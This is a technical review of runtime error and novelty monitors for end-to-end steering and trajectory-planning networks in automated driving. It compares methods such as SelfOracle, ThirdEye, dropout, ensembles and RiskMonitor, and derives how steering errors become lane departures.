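On the snow-covered lane, premise 1 holds and premise 2 fails. The recordings do not determine the predicted error there, so it could just as well have been 15 degrees. A novelty detector would probably respond to the snow, since most of the image has changed.

The straight road at night is a counterexample to premise 1, because the headlights show the lane markings and the regressor steers well. The alarm stays silent, which is correct if it is meant to catch failures but wrong if it is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. A novelty detector would raise an alarm here, and autoencoder monitors in driving simulators did raise extra false alarms in changed conditions.

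At the familiar junction, the alarm correctly warns that the regressor is about to make a large mistake. An engineer would be wrong to take it as a sign of unfamiliarity, because the recordings contain hundreds of similar junctions.

The altered sign is an adversarial input, one that somebody has changed on purpose to make a network fail. A common way to make such inputs is the fast gradient sign method:

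x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the regressor's loss on image x with human angle y, and θ is the regressor's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. In an example from *Task-Aware Novelty Detection*, the 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, an ε of 0.001 changed the steering output from 0 to 26 degrees. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is about a quarter of one step in an image with 256 brightness levels, so rounding would remove the change when the image is saved in an ordinary format.

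The gradient method requires access to the regressor's weights and changes the whole image. Someone who alters a sign can change only a small part of the scene, and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles. However, the pattern can be much stronger. In both cases most of the image looks ordinary, so a novelty detector and an error predictor may both fail to flag the input.

### Training on altered images

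One remedy is to train the error predictor on examples of large errors on strange images. Chen's team did this in every training step. They first updated the regressor and the error predictor on a batch of ordinary images, then attacked the same images with an ε of 0.02 and updated only the error predictor on the attacked versions.

The error predictor's outputs for ordinary and attacked images then hardly overlapped. The separation was worse when the team left attacked images out of training, and also when they finished training the regressor before starting on the error predictor, which they attribute to less variety in the images and errors. This is an argument against freezing the regressor first, but many of the additional errors from training the two together come from a half-trained regressor that won't be used to drive the car.

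In tests with increasing values of ε, the true error and the predicted error rose together. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the method used to make the test images also produced the training examples. A test with brightened images is more informative, since Chen and colleagues do not list brightness changes among their training steps. The predicted error again rose along with the change in the regressor's output, while the reconstruction errors of the autoencoders they compared did not. They plotted these results on normalised scales, so the plots show that the trends match but not that the predictions are accurate in degrees.

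Chen and colleagues also tested whether monitors trained on one set of drives would flag images from another. The three sets were Udacity's recordings from Mountain View in California, a set from the company Comma.ai, and images from a model car on an indoor course. When trained on the Comma.ai set, the error predictor and three of the four autoencoder monitors flagged every image from the other two sets. The fourth autoencoder flagged all the Udacity images but only 5 per cent of the indoor ones. They call such datasets relatively easy to tell apart. The test also counts every flagged image from another dataset as a correct detection, whether or not the regressor steers badly on it.

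Engineers can also create unfamiliar inputs by leaving part of the recordings out of training. In an image classification experiment, Lahlou and colleagues trained on some categories of the training data and recorded the errors on the rest. For steering, an engineer could train a regressor without night drives, record its errors at night, and repeat this for rain or a particular city.

If the final regressor trains on all the drives, including those at night, the error predictor will give false alarms after dark because it learned from a regressor trained without night drives. To avoid this, the error predictor needs information about how familiar an image is to the regressor it is monitoring.

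### Density and variance as extra inputs

DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, supplies this information as extra inputs. In place of the image x alone, the error predictor can receive

φ(x) = (x, s, log q̂(x), log V̂(x))

or some of these four items. The value s is 1 if x was in the main model's training data and 0 otherwise. The density estimate q̂(x) is high where the training data contains many similar inputs. The variance estimate V̂(x) measures how much the outputs of several plausible models differ on x. Both estimates come from the same data as the main model, so they change when that data changes.

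In the night example, the images have a low density relative to a training set without night drives, and the recorded errors are large. The error predictor can learn that low density goes with large errors. Once the final regressor has trained on night drives, these images have a higher density and the predicted error falls. No training set contained snow, so snow images should have an even lower density, and the predicted error should rise if the predictor extends the pattern it learned.

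Lahlou's team showed the benefit of the second network in a one-dimensional example. They fitted a Gaussian process to points on either side of a gap, and it greatly underestimated its uncertainty in the gap. An error predictor that received the model's variance as input learned from held-out points to convert it into errors of a realistic size.

In ablation tests, which remove one input at a time, Lahlou and colleagues report that the image alone is not enough for reliable estimates. Adding the image to the other inputs improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others. They designed the extra inputs mainly for models retrained repeatedly as new data arrives, so those inputs may help less with a regressor that stays fixed.

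DEUP was also tested on a network trained to classify photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. On these inputs, DEUP's predicted errors had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true errors, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. Both methods detected the unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.93, so DEUP's extra training improved the ranking of errors but not detection. House numbers belong to none of the ten categories, so any confident answer is an error, whereas a driving model can steer correctly on an unfamiliar road.

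DEUP also depends on the density estimate being low for unfamiliar inputs. A related score, reconstruction error, failed to flag unfamiliar images in a 2020 experiment by Chen's team. An autoencoder trained on Udacity's street scenes reconstructed plain indoor images more accurately than the street scenes. A simple image can be both unfamiliar and easy to reconstruct, and an error predictor that relied on such a score would treat it as familiar.

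### An error head beside a density model

Wiederer and colleagues kept the two scores separate. Besides the error head, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the trajectory predictor's features on the training data. This model describes the features as a blend of six bell-shaped clusters, and its score is

−log q(h) = −log Σ φ_c N(h | μ_c, Σ_c)

The sum is over all clusters, and cluster c has weight φ_c, centre μ_c and spread Σ_c. A scene whose features lie far from every cluster gets a high score.

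The table compares the scores on two tasks. To measure how well each score ranks errors, the team discarded the forecasts with the highest scores step by step and averaged the remaining error across all steps, so a lower value is better. On all scenes combined, a random order gives 0.536 and a perfect order gives 0.190.

| Score | AUROC for changed conditions | Ranking errors, all scenes | Ranking errors, changed conditions only |
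|---|---|---|---|
| Error head | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.272 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.568 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

The error head ranked errors much better than the Gaussian mixture, even among scenes from changed conditions, which it had not learned to recognise. The Gaussian mixture was better at recognising changed conditions, but its AUROC of 0.568 was still poor, even though the team had chosen the number of clusters on validation data that included such scenes.

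The type of input may explain the low values. The trajectory predictor receives positions, speeds and a map instead of camera images, so snow affects its input only through the way people drive and walk. Snow visibly changes a camera image of a road, so a density model might detect it more easily there. But the Gaussian mixture uses the same features as the forecasts, so it cannot distinguish two scenes that produce identical features.

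A car could sound an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. Setting each threshold at the 99.5th percentile of that score on familiar inputs flags at most 1 per cent of them. Of the four scenes, the error head should catch the junction, and the density model may catch the snow. The alarm may also flag the harmless night road, and it could miss the altered sign. Wiederer and colleagues do not specify how a planner should use the scores.

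### Rebuilding saliency maps

An autoencoder that reconstructs a steering regressor's saliency maps can provide the novelty score. In 2019, Chen and colleagues built one for 60-by-160-pixel maps. Its three hidden layers have 64, 16 and 64 units, so it compresses each map's 9,600 pixel values into 16 numbers. They expected an unfamiliar scene to produce a garbled map because the regressor would not detect the features it had learned to use.

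They trained the autoencoder to maximise structural similarity between a map and its rebuilt copy, instead of minimising the squared difference between pixels. For corresponding patches x and y of 11 by 11 pixels, the similarity is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The covariance is high only if light and dark areas fall in the same places, so a blurred copy of a lane marking gets a low score.

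The autoencoder was trained on 80 per cent of Udacity's more than 45,000 images. The average similarity was about 0.7 on 500 of the remaining images and almost zero on 500 images from the indoor course, all of which the monitor flagged. Squared error on the original camera images separated the two sets much less clearly.

When the team added random noise to Udacity images, the separation was smaller, because the saliency maps still showed some lane markings. Squared error on the maps could not detect the noise. The 2019 experiments included no adversarial attacks. In the team's 2020 comparison, autoencoders separated attacked images from ordinary ones better when they used saliency maps instead of camera images, but with considerable overlap.

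### Comparing two steering networks

Two steering networks can be checked against each other without any record of past errors. Training does not determine either network's output on an unfamiliar input, so the two may give different angles. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on the first version of Tesla's Autopilot. They built a second network similar to PilotNet, except that its input showed how the view had changed over the past second.

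The monitor limits both steering angles to ten degrees either side of straight and divides them by ten. It then adds up the differences between them over 30 frames, or one second. The best threshold was a total of 10, or an average difference of 3.3 degrees.

The team had data from 420 hours of Autopilot driving by 16 cars, including 6,500 disengagements, some by the driver and some by Autopilot. They wanted the monitor to flag the period from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it. On a test set with equal numbers of windows inside and outside these periods, it classified 90.4 per cent of the windows correctly.

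Disengagements are much rarer on the road. If all 6,500 occurred within the 420 hours, the six-second periods around them would cover about 2.6 per cent of the driving. With an error rate of 9.6 per cent on both kinds of window, only about one flagged window in five would be near a disengagement.

The two systems were also less independent than Fridman and colleagues suggest. The second network learned from recordings of Autopilot's steering, so it may have copied some of Autopilot's mistakes, and the monitor can't detect a mistake that both systems make. In a separate experiment, the team compared two image classifiers trained on the same photographs and found that both gave the same wrong answer on 42 per cent of the images that the main classifier got wrong. Two steering networks that both learned to follow lane markings might likewise follow the same ruts in the snow.

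### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

Guérin and colleagues object that a monitor should detect a model's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a substitute for them. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the correct one. For a steering regressor, "correct" would mean an error below the failure threshold. A perfect monitor flags every input outside this set and no others.

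A perfect novelty detector would instead flag the night road and accept the junction. Which inputs count as familiar is also a matter of judgement, as the brightened photographs show. The scope changes with the model, but the set of familiar inputs depends only on the training data.

Their experiments combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks and six monitors. They conclude that excellent results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. The experiments used image classifiers, which are certain to be wrong on some unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about a frog. Almost any road has a correct steering angle, so a steering model can still be right on an unfamiliar road, and the objection to these tests is probably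 stronger for steering.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for aircraft landing and calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs at best a rough proxy for model errors. For the trajectory planner VAD, novelty scores predicted failures at close to chance level.

Even error can be the wrong thing to detect, because some errors have no consequences. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that was expected to go straight on but turns. The forecast is equally wrong whichever way the car turns, but the mistake is dangerous only if the car enters the automated vehicle's lane. The paper's monitor calculates how badly each forecast future would affect the vehicle's plan, and sounds an alarm only if what actually happens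 ranks among the worst of these. A steering monitor could similarly treat an error towards oncoming traffic as worse than an equal error towards an empty verge.

There is still a good case for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should test monitors on the model's errors because they can calculate those errors from labelled data. This reasoning applies only to conditions that the data covers. If nobody has recorded a drive in snow, nobody can measure how often the regressor fails there or how often the error predictor misses a failure.

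A predicted error of one degree is based on the errors from many similar frames when the car is on an ordinary street, but on none when the lane is covered in snow. A novelty detector can flag the second estimate as unsupported, though it cannot show whether the steering is wrong. It also identifies frames worth recording for the next round of training, including those on which the regressor happened to steer well.

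The objection matters most when flagging an input has a disruptive consequence, such as handing control to the driver. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a car could simply slow down in a highly novel situation. A car could do this whenever the novelty score is high and ask the driver to take over only when the predicted error is high. It would then slow down on the harmless night road without interrupting the driver.

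## From a wrong steering angle to a driving failure

An alarm is useful only if it sounds before the car leaves its lane or hits something. The true steering error on one frame is a poor predictor of either. An error of ten degrees at the steering wheel barely matters in a car park, but can put a car into the next lane on a motorway. The outcome depends on the car's speed, how long the error lasts, and whether the regressor steers back once the camera shows the car drifting.

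### How far a steering error moves a car

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive the sideways distance from the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without slipping. If the car travels at speed v, has a wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and turns its front wheels by a small angle δ in radians, its heading changes at the rate

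v tan δ / L ≈ vδ / L

Now let the steering be wrong by a constant amount e. After t seconds the car points vet/L radians away from the intended direction, so it moves sideways at v times that angle, or v²et/L. Adding up this sideways speed over T seconds gives the offset

y = v²T²e / (2L)

Doubling the speed makes the offset four times as large, because the car turns away from its path twice as fast and also travels twice as fast in the wrong direction. Doubling the duration has the same effect.

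Solving for e gives the largest constant error that keeps the car within a given offset:

e_max = 2Ly / (v²T²)

Ghalan and colleagues applied this limit to a simulated car with 0.67 metres of free lane on each side. After finding the steering bias at which simulated laps began to leave the lane, they set T to 1.85 seconds. At the car's constant speed of 8.9 metres per second, the limit was 0.84 degrees at the road wheels.

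Drivers and most driving datasets measure the angle at the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels. Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, half a metre of room on each side, and an assumed steering ratio of 15, so that 15 degrees at the steering wheel turn the road wheels by one degree. At 10 metres per second,

e_max = 2 × 2.8 × 0.5 / (10² × 1.85²) = 0.0082 radians

which is 0.47 degrees at the road wheels or 7 degrees at the steering wheel. At 25 metres per second the limit falls to about 1 degree at the steering wheel.

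| Speed | Largest error within 0.5 m | Offset from a five-degree error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 28° | 0.09 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7.0° | 0.36 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 3.1° | 0.80 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.8° | 1.42 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 1.1° | 2.22 m |

The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85-second duration at one low speed in a simulator, and a steering error may last shorter or longer on a motorway. If it lasted 1.5 seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time to a surprise, the limits would be 10.7 degrees at 10 metres per second and 1.7 degrees at 25. The model also leaves out tyre slip, which matters more at high speed.

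### What five degrees means at different speeds

In this example, a five-degree error moves the car the full half metre sideways at 43 km/h. A fixed five-degree failure threshold, like the one Hecker's and Mohseni's teams used, is therefore too strict in slow traffic and too loose on fast roads. At 90 km/h, a constant four-degree error moves the car 1.8 metres sideways, yet every frame counts as harmless under that threshold. A monitor that flagged those frames would be penalised for false alarms.

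How far the car moves sideways depends as much on where the angle is measured as on the speed. If the five degrees referred to the road wheels rather than the steering wheel, the same car at 36 km/h would move 5.3 metres sideways in 1.85 seconds.

An engineer can avoid both problems by setting the failure threshold in metres and converting each true error into an offset, using the car's recorded speed at that moment. The error predictor doesn't need retraining, because the speed is also available while driving. The engineer multiplies the predicted error by v²T²/(2L) and sets the alarm threshold from the distribution of these predicted offsets.

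This conversion still treats the error on one frame as if it lasted 1.85 seconds. Hecker's driving model had a mean absolute error of 3.66 degrees, which would amount to 1.6 metres at 90 km/h if the error kept its sign. Most of the errors probably did not last that long. Two careful drivers on the same motorway may easily differ in steering angle by more than a degree at any moment because both keep making small corrections, yet both stay in lane. A one-degree failure threshold applied to single frames would count much of this harmless variation as failure.

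### Brief errors and lasting errors

For an error e(t) that changes over time, the same derivation gives

y = (v²/L) ∫ (T − t) e(t) dt, for t from 0 to T

The factor T − t gives early errors more weight, because the car has longer to travel in the wrong direction afterwards.

Three cases at 36 km/h show how much the duration of a steering error matters. A 20-degree error lasting one frame (a thirtieth of a second) leaves the car 5 centimetres off its path after 1.85 seconds. If the next frame has a 20-degree error the other way, the car returns to its original heading and ends up about a millimetre off. A constant 7-degree error moves the car half a metre in the same time. With a failure threshold of 5 degrees, the first case counts as one failure and the second as two, although neither case matters.

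A brief steering error has a larger effect at high speed. At 90 km/h, the single frame with a 20-degree error would put the car off course by 32 centimetres if nothing corrected it, although a real steering motor would reduce the effect because it takes time to turn the wheels.

Ghalan and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests when they first judged each steering network by its worst single frame. This measure rejected networks that stayed in the lane. It also ranked two test cases in the wrong order, which no choice of threshold could fix. They switched to the average signed deviation along the route, in which brief errors in opposite directions cancel.

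Like the worst-frame test, an error predictor trained on absolute errors cannot distinguish a stretch where the error alternates between three degrees left and three degrees right from one where it stays at three degrees left. It outputs three degrees for both. A signed prediction would distinguish them, but a second network can hardly predict the sign of the error.

A better target might be the size of the offset. For each recorded frame, an engineer would put the regressor's signed errors over the next two seconds into the integral above and store the absolute value of the result. Errors that alternate in sign would then cancel before the second network was trained on them, while lasting errors would not. Hecker's team also labelled scenes by the two seconds that followed, but they labelled a scene hazardous if the error exceeded their threshold at any moment in that time.

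### When the car's drift changes the image

The offset formula assumes that the steering error stays constant while the car drifts. In closed loop, the drift changes the camera image, which may change the regressor's output.

Suppose a regressor steers two degrees too far right on a straight road, but also steers back towards the centre by ten degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. The car settles 20 centimetres to the right of the centre, where the two effects cancel. A regressor with the same bias but no such correction would let the car drift half a metre to the right in 3.5 seconds at 36 km/h. On a recorded drive, where the human driver keeps the car centred, both regressors have a true error of two degrees on every frame.

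The drift can also make the error grow. A small steering bias moves the car off-centre, producing views that recordings of competent drivers rarely contain. The regressor makes larger errors on these views, and those errors move the car further off-centre. An error predictor trained on the same recordings also has few examples of the errors that arise during a drift, when an alarm is most urgent.

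Ghalan and colleagues closed this gap for their steering networks with dataset aggregation (DAgger). A partly trained network drives the route in simulation. When it drifts off course, an automatic expert controller supplies the correct steering command, and the team adds the image and command to the training data before training again. The same frames could give an error predictor examples of off-centre errors, because the expert's command replaces the missing human steering angle. The method needs a simulator or a safety driver because the car has to make the mistakes first.

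### Steering bias compared with lane departures

Ghalan and colleagues also tested how well a calculated steering deviation predicts what a car does in closed loop. They used a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners, both in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Then they let all four networks drive.

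Separately, they calculated how far each condition could shift the steering. They took a clear and a disturbed image from exactly the same camera position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear)

where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full disturbance). A technique called bound propagation then follows the whole range of blends through the network's layers and returns limits that the steering output cannot exceed for any s. The team averaged the shift along the route and compared it with the limit from the offset formula. They measured the shift from the network's own output on the clear image, so it is not a true error.

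On the highway, the calculation agreed with the drives in all six cases outside clear conditions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the 1.85 seconds came from the same road, although the results would hold for a fairly wide range of durations. On the arterial road, where the team reused the value unchanged, four of six cases agreed. In the other two, the network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the calculation did not classify it as safe. The calculation was stricter than the drives because it assumed the strength of the fog or darkness could vary from place to place in the most harmful way.

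On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, although its average steering shift in those conditions was only 0.69 and 0.37 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, where the average shift reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. But the car was driving in the full-strength conditions, so a larger shift at a weaker setting does not show why it left its lane.

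The averaging is a more likely cause. The calculation covered 133 places on a lap that takes about four minutes. If the steering shift were three times the limit at five neighbouring places, which is more than enough to take the car out of its lane, those places would add only 0.11 times the limit to the average. A shift to the left in one part of the lap would also cancel a shift to the right in another. Steering error needs to be judged over a window longer than a single frame and shorter than a whole lap, and the offset formula suggests about two seconds.

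### SelfOracle and the reconstruction error

In a simulator, researchers can count crashes and lane departures instead of measuring steering error in degrees. Several groups have tested monitors this way in a simulator from the online school Udacity, using steering networks based on PilotNet.

Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella tested SelfOracle, their monitor based on reconstruction error, in 72 simulations of two laps each, with three driving models on three tracks at up to 48 km/h. Some drives were ordinary, and the others added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, alone or combined. Each effect grew and faded over a minute. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

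The best autoencoder had a detection rate of 77 per cent, with false alarms in 4.6 per cent of ordinary windows, not the 1 per cent given in the paper's introduction. In changed conditions, only 28 per cent of its alarms came before a failure. A much simpler autoencoder with a single hidden layer had a detection rate of 72 per cent.

Detection hardly declined when the team required warnings six seconds ahead. The researchers advise caution, because the bad weather in their simulations builds up gradually and the images are already unusual long before a crash. One would expect this result from a monitor that detects bad weather rather than an approaching failure.

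SelfOracle also uses nothing from the driving model except, indirectly, the images that model was trained on. Its score for a given scene is therefore the same whether the model driving through it is well or badly trained.

### ThirdEye and attention maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that does depend on the driving model. It uses attention maps, also called saliency maps. A method called SmoothGrad makes each map by calculating, for every pixel, how much a small change in brightness would change the steering angle. It does this for 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results.

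The monitor reduces each map to one number. Besides average brightness and reconstruction error, the team tried the average change from one map to the next:

(1/n) Σₚ (hₜ(p) − hₜ₋₁(p))

where hₜ(p) is the map's value at pixel p at time t, and n is the number of values. The idea was that rapidly changing maps are a sign of an unsure model. As printed, however, the formula lets increases and decreases cancel, so it measures only the change in the map's total brightness. If the bright area jumped from the lane markings to the sky at the same brightness, the score would be zero.

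The team tested ThirdEye on 349 failures. About a third came from bad weather or darkness. The rest came from 20 mutants, which are deliberately faulty versions of the driving model, for example ones trained with wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. The mutants drove in sunshine. The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in sunny conditions.

The score based on change caught 99 per cent of failures, averaged over tests requiring one, two and three seconds of warning, and 44 per cent of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle caught 86 per cent of the same failures, with 31 per cent of alarms correct. The gap was wider for the mutants, where ThirdEye caught all failures with three seconds of warning and SelfOracle caught 54 per cent. The mutants drove on sunny roads like those in SelfOracle's training images, so little was unfamiliar to its autoencoder until the car was already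 in an odd position. In one example, SelfOracle's score passed the threshold only after the car had left the road.

Stocco and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which three seconds was enough time to avoid a failure. At 48 km/h, a car covers 40 metres in that time.

### Dropout and the spread of outputs

Michelmore and colleagues used dropout, the random switching-off of network units, to estimate the driving network's own uncertainty. For a steering regressor, the score is the variance of the angles from 128 runs. For their classifier, which assigns probabilities to steering intervals, the most useful score was mutual information:

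I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities from run i, p̄ is their average over N runs, and H is entropy, which is zero if one interval has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

Mutual information is high when the individual runs are confident but disagree. If half the runs are certain of a left turn and half are certain of a right turn, the average is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.69. Each run has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If every run gives left and right equal probability, the average and each run all have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. A well-trained network should produce the second pattern at a junction where drivers go both ways. Mutual information can therefore leave out irreducible error, which an error predictor includes.

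These scores were tested on 200 hand-labelled images. An angle counted as safe if a straight line in that direction, covering about three seconds of travel, stayed on the road. The regressor's variance detected unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance, and the classifier's mutual information reached 0.77.

In a separate test on crashes, mutual information worked best three seconds ahead, where it flagged 73 per cent of crashes but also 28 per cent of normal moments, too many false alarms for any driver to tolerate. In the first five crashes, the score first passed a threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. The networks drove poorly. The regressor crashed about twice per lap at roughly 24 km/h, and the classifier crashed at most about once per lap. Despite the 128 runs, a desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six images a second.

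### Ensembles and a comparison on the same failures

A deep ensemble replaces the random switching-off with several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The variance of their steering angles is the score. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared this method with dropout, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, using 265 failures from the ThirdEye team's collection. The table gives averages over the three kinds of test (severe weather and darkness, milder weather, and mutants).

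| Monitor | Failures caught, 1–3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% | over 100 times an ensemble's |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 84% | 17.7 ms |

The ensemble of five is the most practical choice here. It caught about as many failures as any other monitor, raised fewer false alarms than all but the larger ensembles, and was the fastest. It was fast partly because the steering networks are small, at 4.7 megabytes each, and ran in parallel on an ordinary processor. Running five copies of a large trajectory planner would take far more computation.

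Dropout with 128 runs took 46.9 milliseconds and was no better than with 32 runs. Memory use ranged from about 0.6 gigabytes for dropout to 27.6 for SelfOracle, with ThirdEye at 7.3. SelfOracle's figure is so large for an autoencoder working on small images that it probably comes from the test program rather than the method.

SelfOracle caught 95 per cent of failures in severe weather and darkness but only 57 per cent of those caused by mutants, a difference hidden by its average. The ensemble of five caught 100 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second.

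The comparison favours the ensembles in some respects. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best results on the test failures, whereas an engineer has to choose one before the failures happen. The evidence on false alarms is also thin. The researchers say in one place that they counted false alarms in ordinary sunny drives, which totalled only three laps, and in another that they measured the share of alarms that were correct in abnormal conditions. If the sunny laps are the source, a figure near 100 per cent means that the monitor raised almost no alarms in three laps, and how often it would raise false alarms in harmless rain is unknown.

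The ensembles also did not measure the uncertainty of the model that was driving. The team trained new networks, kept those that drove well, and apparently ran them on images recorded while other models drove. For the mutants, this means the ensembles measured how much the steering predictions of several healthy networks differed in situations a faulty network had got into. That difference can make a good monitor, similar to the second steering network that Fridman's team ran alongside Tesla's Autopilot, but it has little to do with the faulty network's own confidence.

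Even the ranking of the older monitors depends on how they are tested. In the ThirdEye study, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57 on a combined measure that weights detection more heavily than false alarms. Grewal and colleagues reported 66 for ThirdEye and 75 for SelfOracle. They attribute the change to their detection windows, which they matched to each simulation's actual frame rate, but they also let SelfOracle use a higher threshold than ThirdEye.

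### How an error predictor would compare

None of these monitors is trained on the steering errors a driving model makes on held-out drives. Dropout and ensembles use networks trained to copy human steering, but not to predict the size of those errors.

None of the four studies tests an error predictor either, so they don't show whether one would catch more of the same crashes. The ThirdEye paper mentions Mohseni's work with saliency maps but compares its monitor only with SelfOracle. The nearest comparisons used recorded data, with no car that could crash. Hecker's failure predictor beat dropout on Swiss roads, and Shao's error predictor ranked forecast errors slightly better than an ensemble of five.

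A direct test might find that an error predictor does better than SelfOracle on mutants, where SelfOracle was weakest. A mutant fails on ordinary roads, and if it fails there repeatedly, held-out drives will contain its mistakes and the error predictor can learn them. In snow or fog, the error predictor has no recorded errors to learn from and could predict either a high or a low error, while SelfOracle did well in the more severe conditions.

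A fair test would also have to account for closed-loop drift. An error predictor trained only on recordings from centred cars might underestimate the error in the last seconds before a lane departure. Ensembles do not need examples of those errors, and disagreement among their networks may rise as the views become less familiar.

### Learning from interventions on test drives

A monitor can also learn directly from disengagements, the moments when automated driving had to stop. Kuhn (2022) trained a monitor on recorded disengagements in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich written in collaboration with BMW. These labels include the effects of speed, duration and surroundings, and nobody has to decide how many degrees of steering error count as a failure.

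Kuhn trained three classifiers to distinguish ten-second driving sequences that ended in a disengagement from successful ones. One received the car's speed, steering angle, accelerations and turning rate, another received the paths that the system planned, and the third received camera images. Average accuracy was 78.8 per cent with the car's motion, 79.6 per cent with planned paths and 85.1 per cent with images. Combining the outputs of all three raised it to 89.1 per cent.

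The combined monitor still predicted more than 86 per cent of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false positive rate below 15 per cent. Most of the simulator studies required a shorter warning. But disengagements are rare in ordinary driving. If a car needed one intervention an hour and the monitor wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the other ten-second stretches, it would raise about 54 false alarms for each intervention.

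Disengagements also don't show whether the system would have recovered, because the safety driver takes over first. A cautious driver may take over when another might have waited. A monitor trained on disengagements therefore learns to predict a mix of system failures and drivers' loss of confidence in the system. That may be acceptable for deciding when to hand over control, but simulated failures are better evidence of how often the car would have left its lane, because no one intervenes to prevent them.

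## Error prediction for planners that output whole trajectories

Many current end-to-end driving models output a path instead of a steering angle. UniAD, a planner from 2023, outputs the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. One part of the network detects and tracks other road users, another forecasts where they will go, and a third plans the path.

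A planned path can differ from a human driver's in speed and timing as well as steering, and the distance between them is a poor measure of danger. If the human sets off from a traffic light a second earlier than the planner would, the planned position after three seconds is several metres behind the human's, although the plan is safe. Another plan might differ by only half a metre and hit a cyclist. Advani and colleagues found that VAD's planned position three seconds into the future was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's in 79.2 per cent of frames, but more than a metre to the side in only 31.5 per cent. An error predictor trained on total distance would therefore learn more about speed and timing than about steering.

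Planners train on many loss terms, including one for copying the human's path and one for avoiding collisions, so the engineer has to choose which error the second network should predict. A steering regressor outputs only an angle, but a planner also outputs the objects it detected and their forecast paths, so even a simple program can monitor it by checking whether the planned path runs into a forecast one.

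### Predicting whether a plan collides

Ziliang Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Linköping University in Sweden, built a monitor for planners of this kind called RiskMonitor and described it in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised 2026). RiskMonitor is a loss predictor, like Yoo and Kweon's head, but it predicts only the planner's collision loss. The planner's weights stay frozen.

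RiskMonitor estimates the probability that the collision loss is above zero at any point on the path, rather than the size of the loss. The loss adds up how much the boxes around the car and other road users overlap. It doesn't include speed, so slowly scraping a parked van could produce a larger loss than clipping a cyclist at 50 km/h.

This label covers much more than crashes. The loss is positive if another road user comes within one metre of the planned path. It also uses boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, which are too large for vehicles standing at an angle. Between 7.4 and 8.1 per cent of plans on new drives counted as collisions, depending on the planner. In UniAD's own evaluation, the collision rate three seconds ahead is 0.6 per cent, but this is measured after the planner has adjusted its path to avoid collisions.

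Because collisions are rare even under this label, a network could be right 92 per cent of the time by never predicting one. Xiong and colleagues therefore train four networks and average their outputs. With 1,000 collisions and 12,000 harmless plans, each network would receive all 1,000 collisions and a different 3,000 harmless plans. Collisions get a weight of 0.75 and harmless plans 0.25, so both groups count equally.

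The networks train on the focal loss, which for a single plan is

−w(1 − p)² log p

where w is the weight and p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If p is 0.9, the factor (1 − p)² reduces the loss to a hundredth of its usual value. If p is 0.3, the loss keeps about half its value. Easy examples, such as empty roads, therefore have little influence on training.

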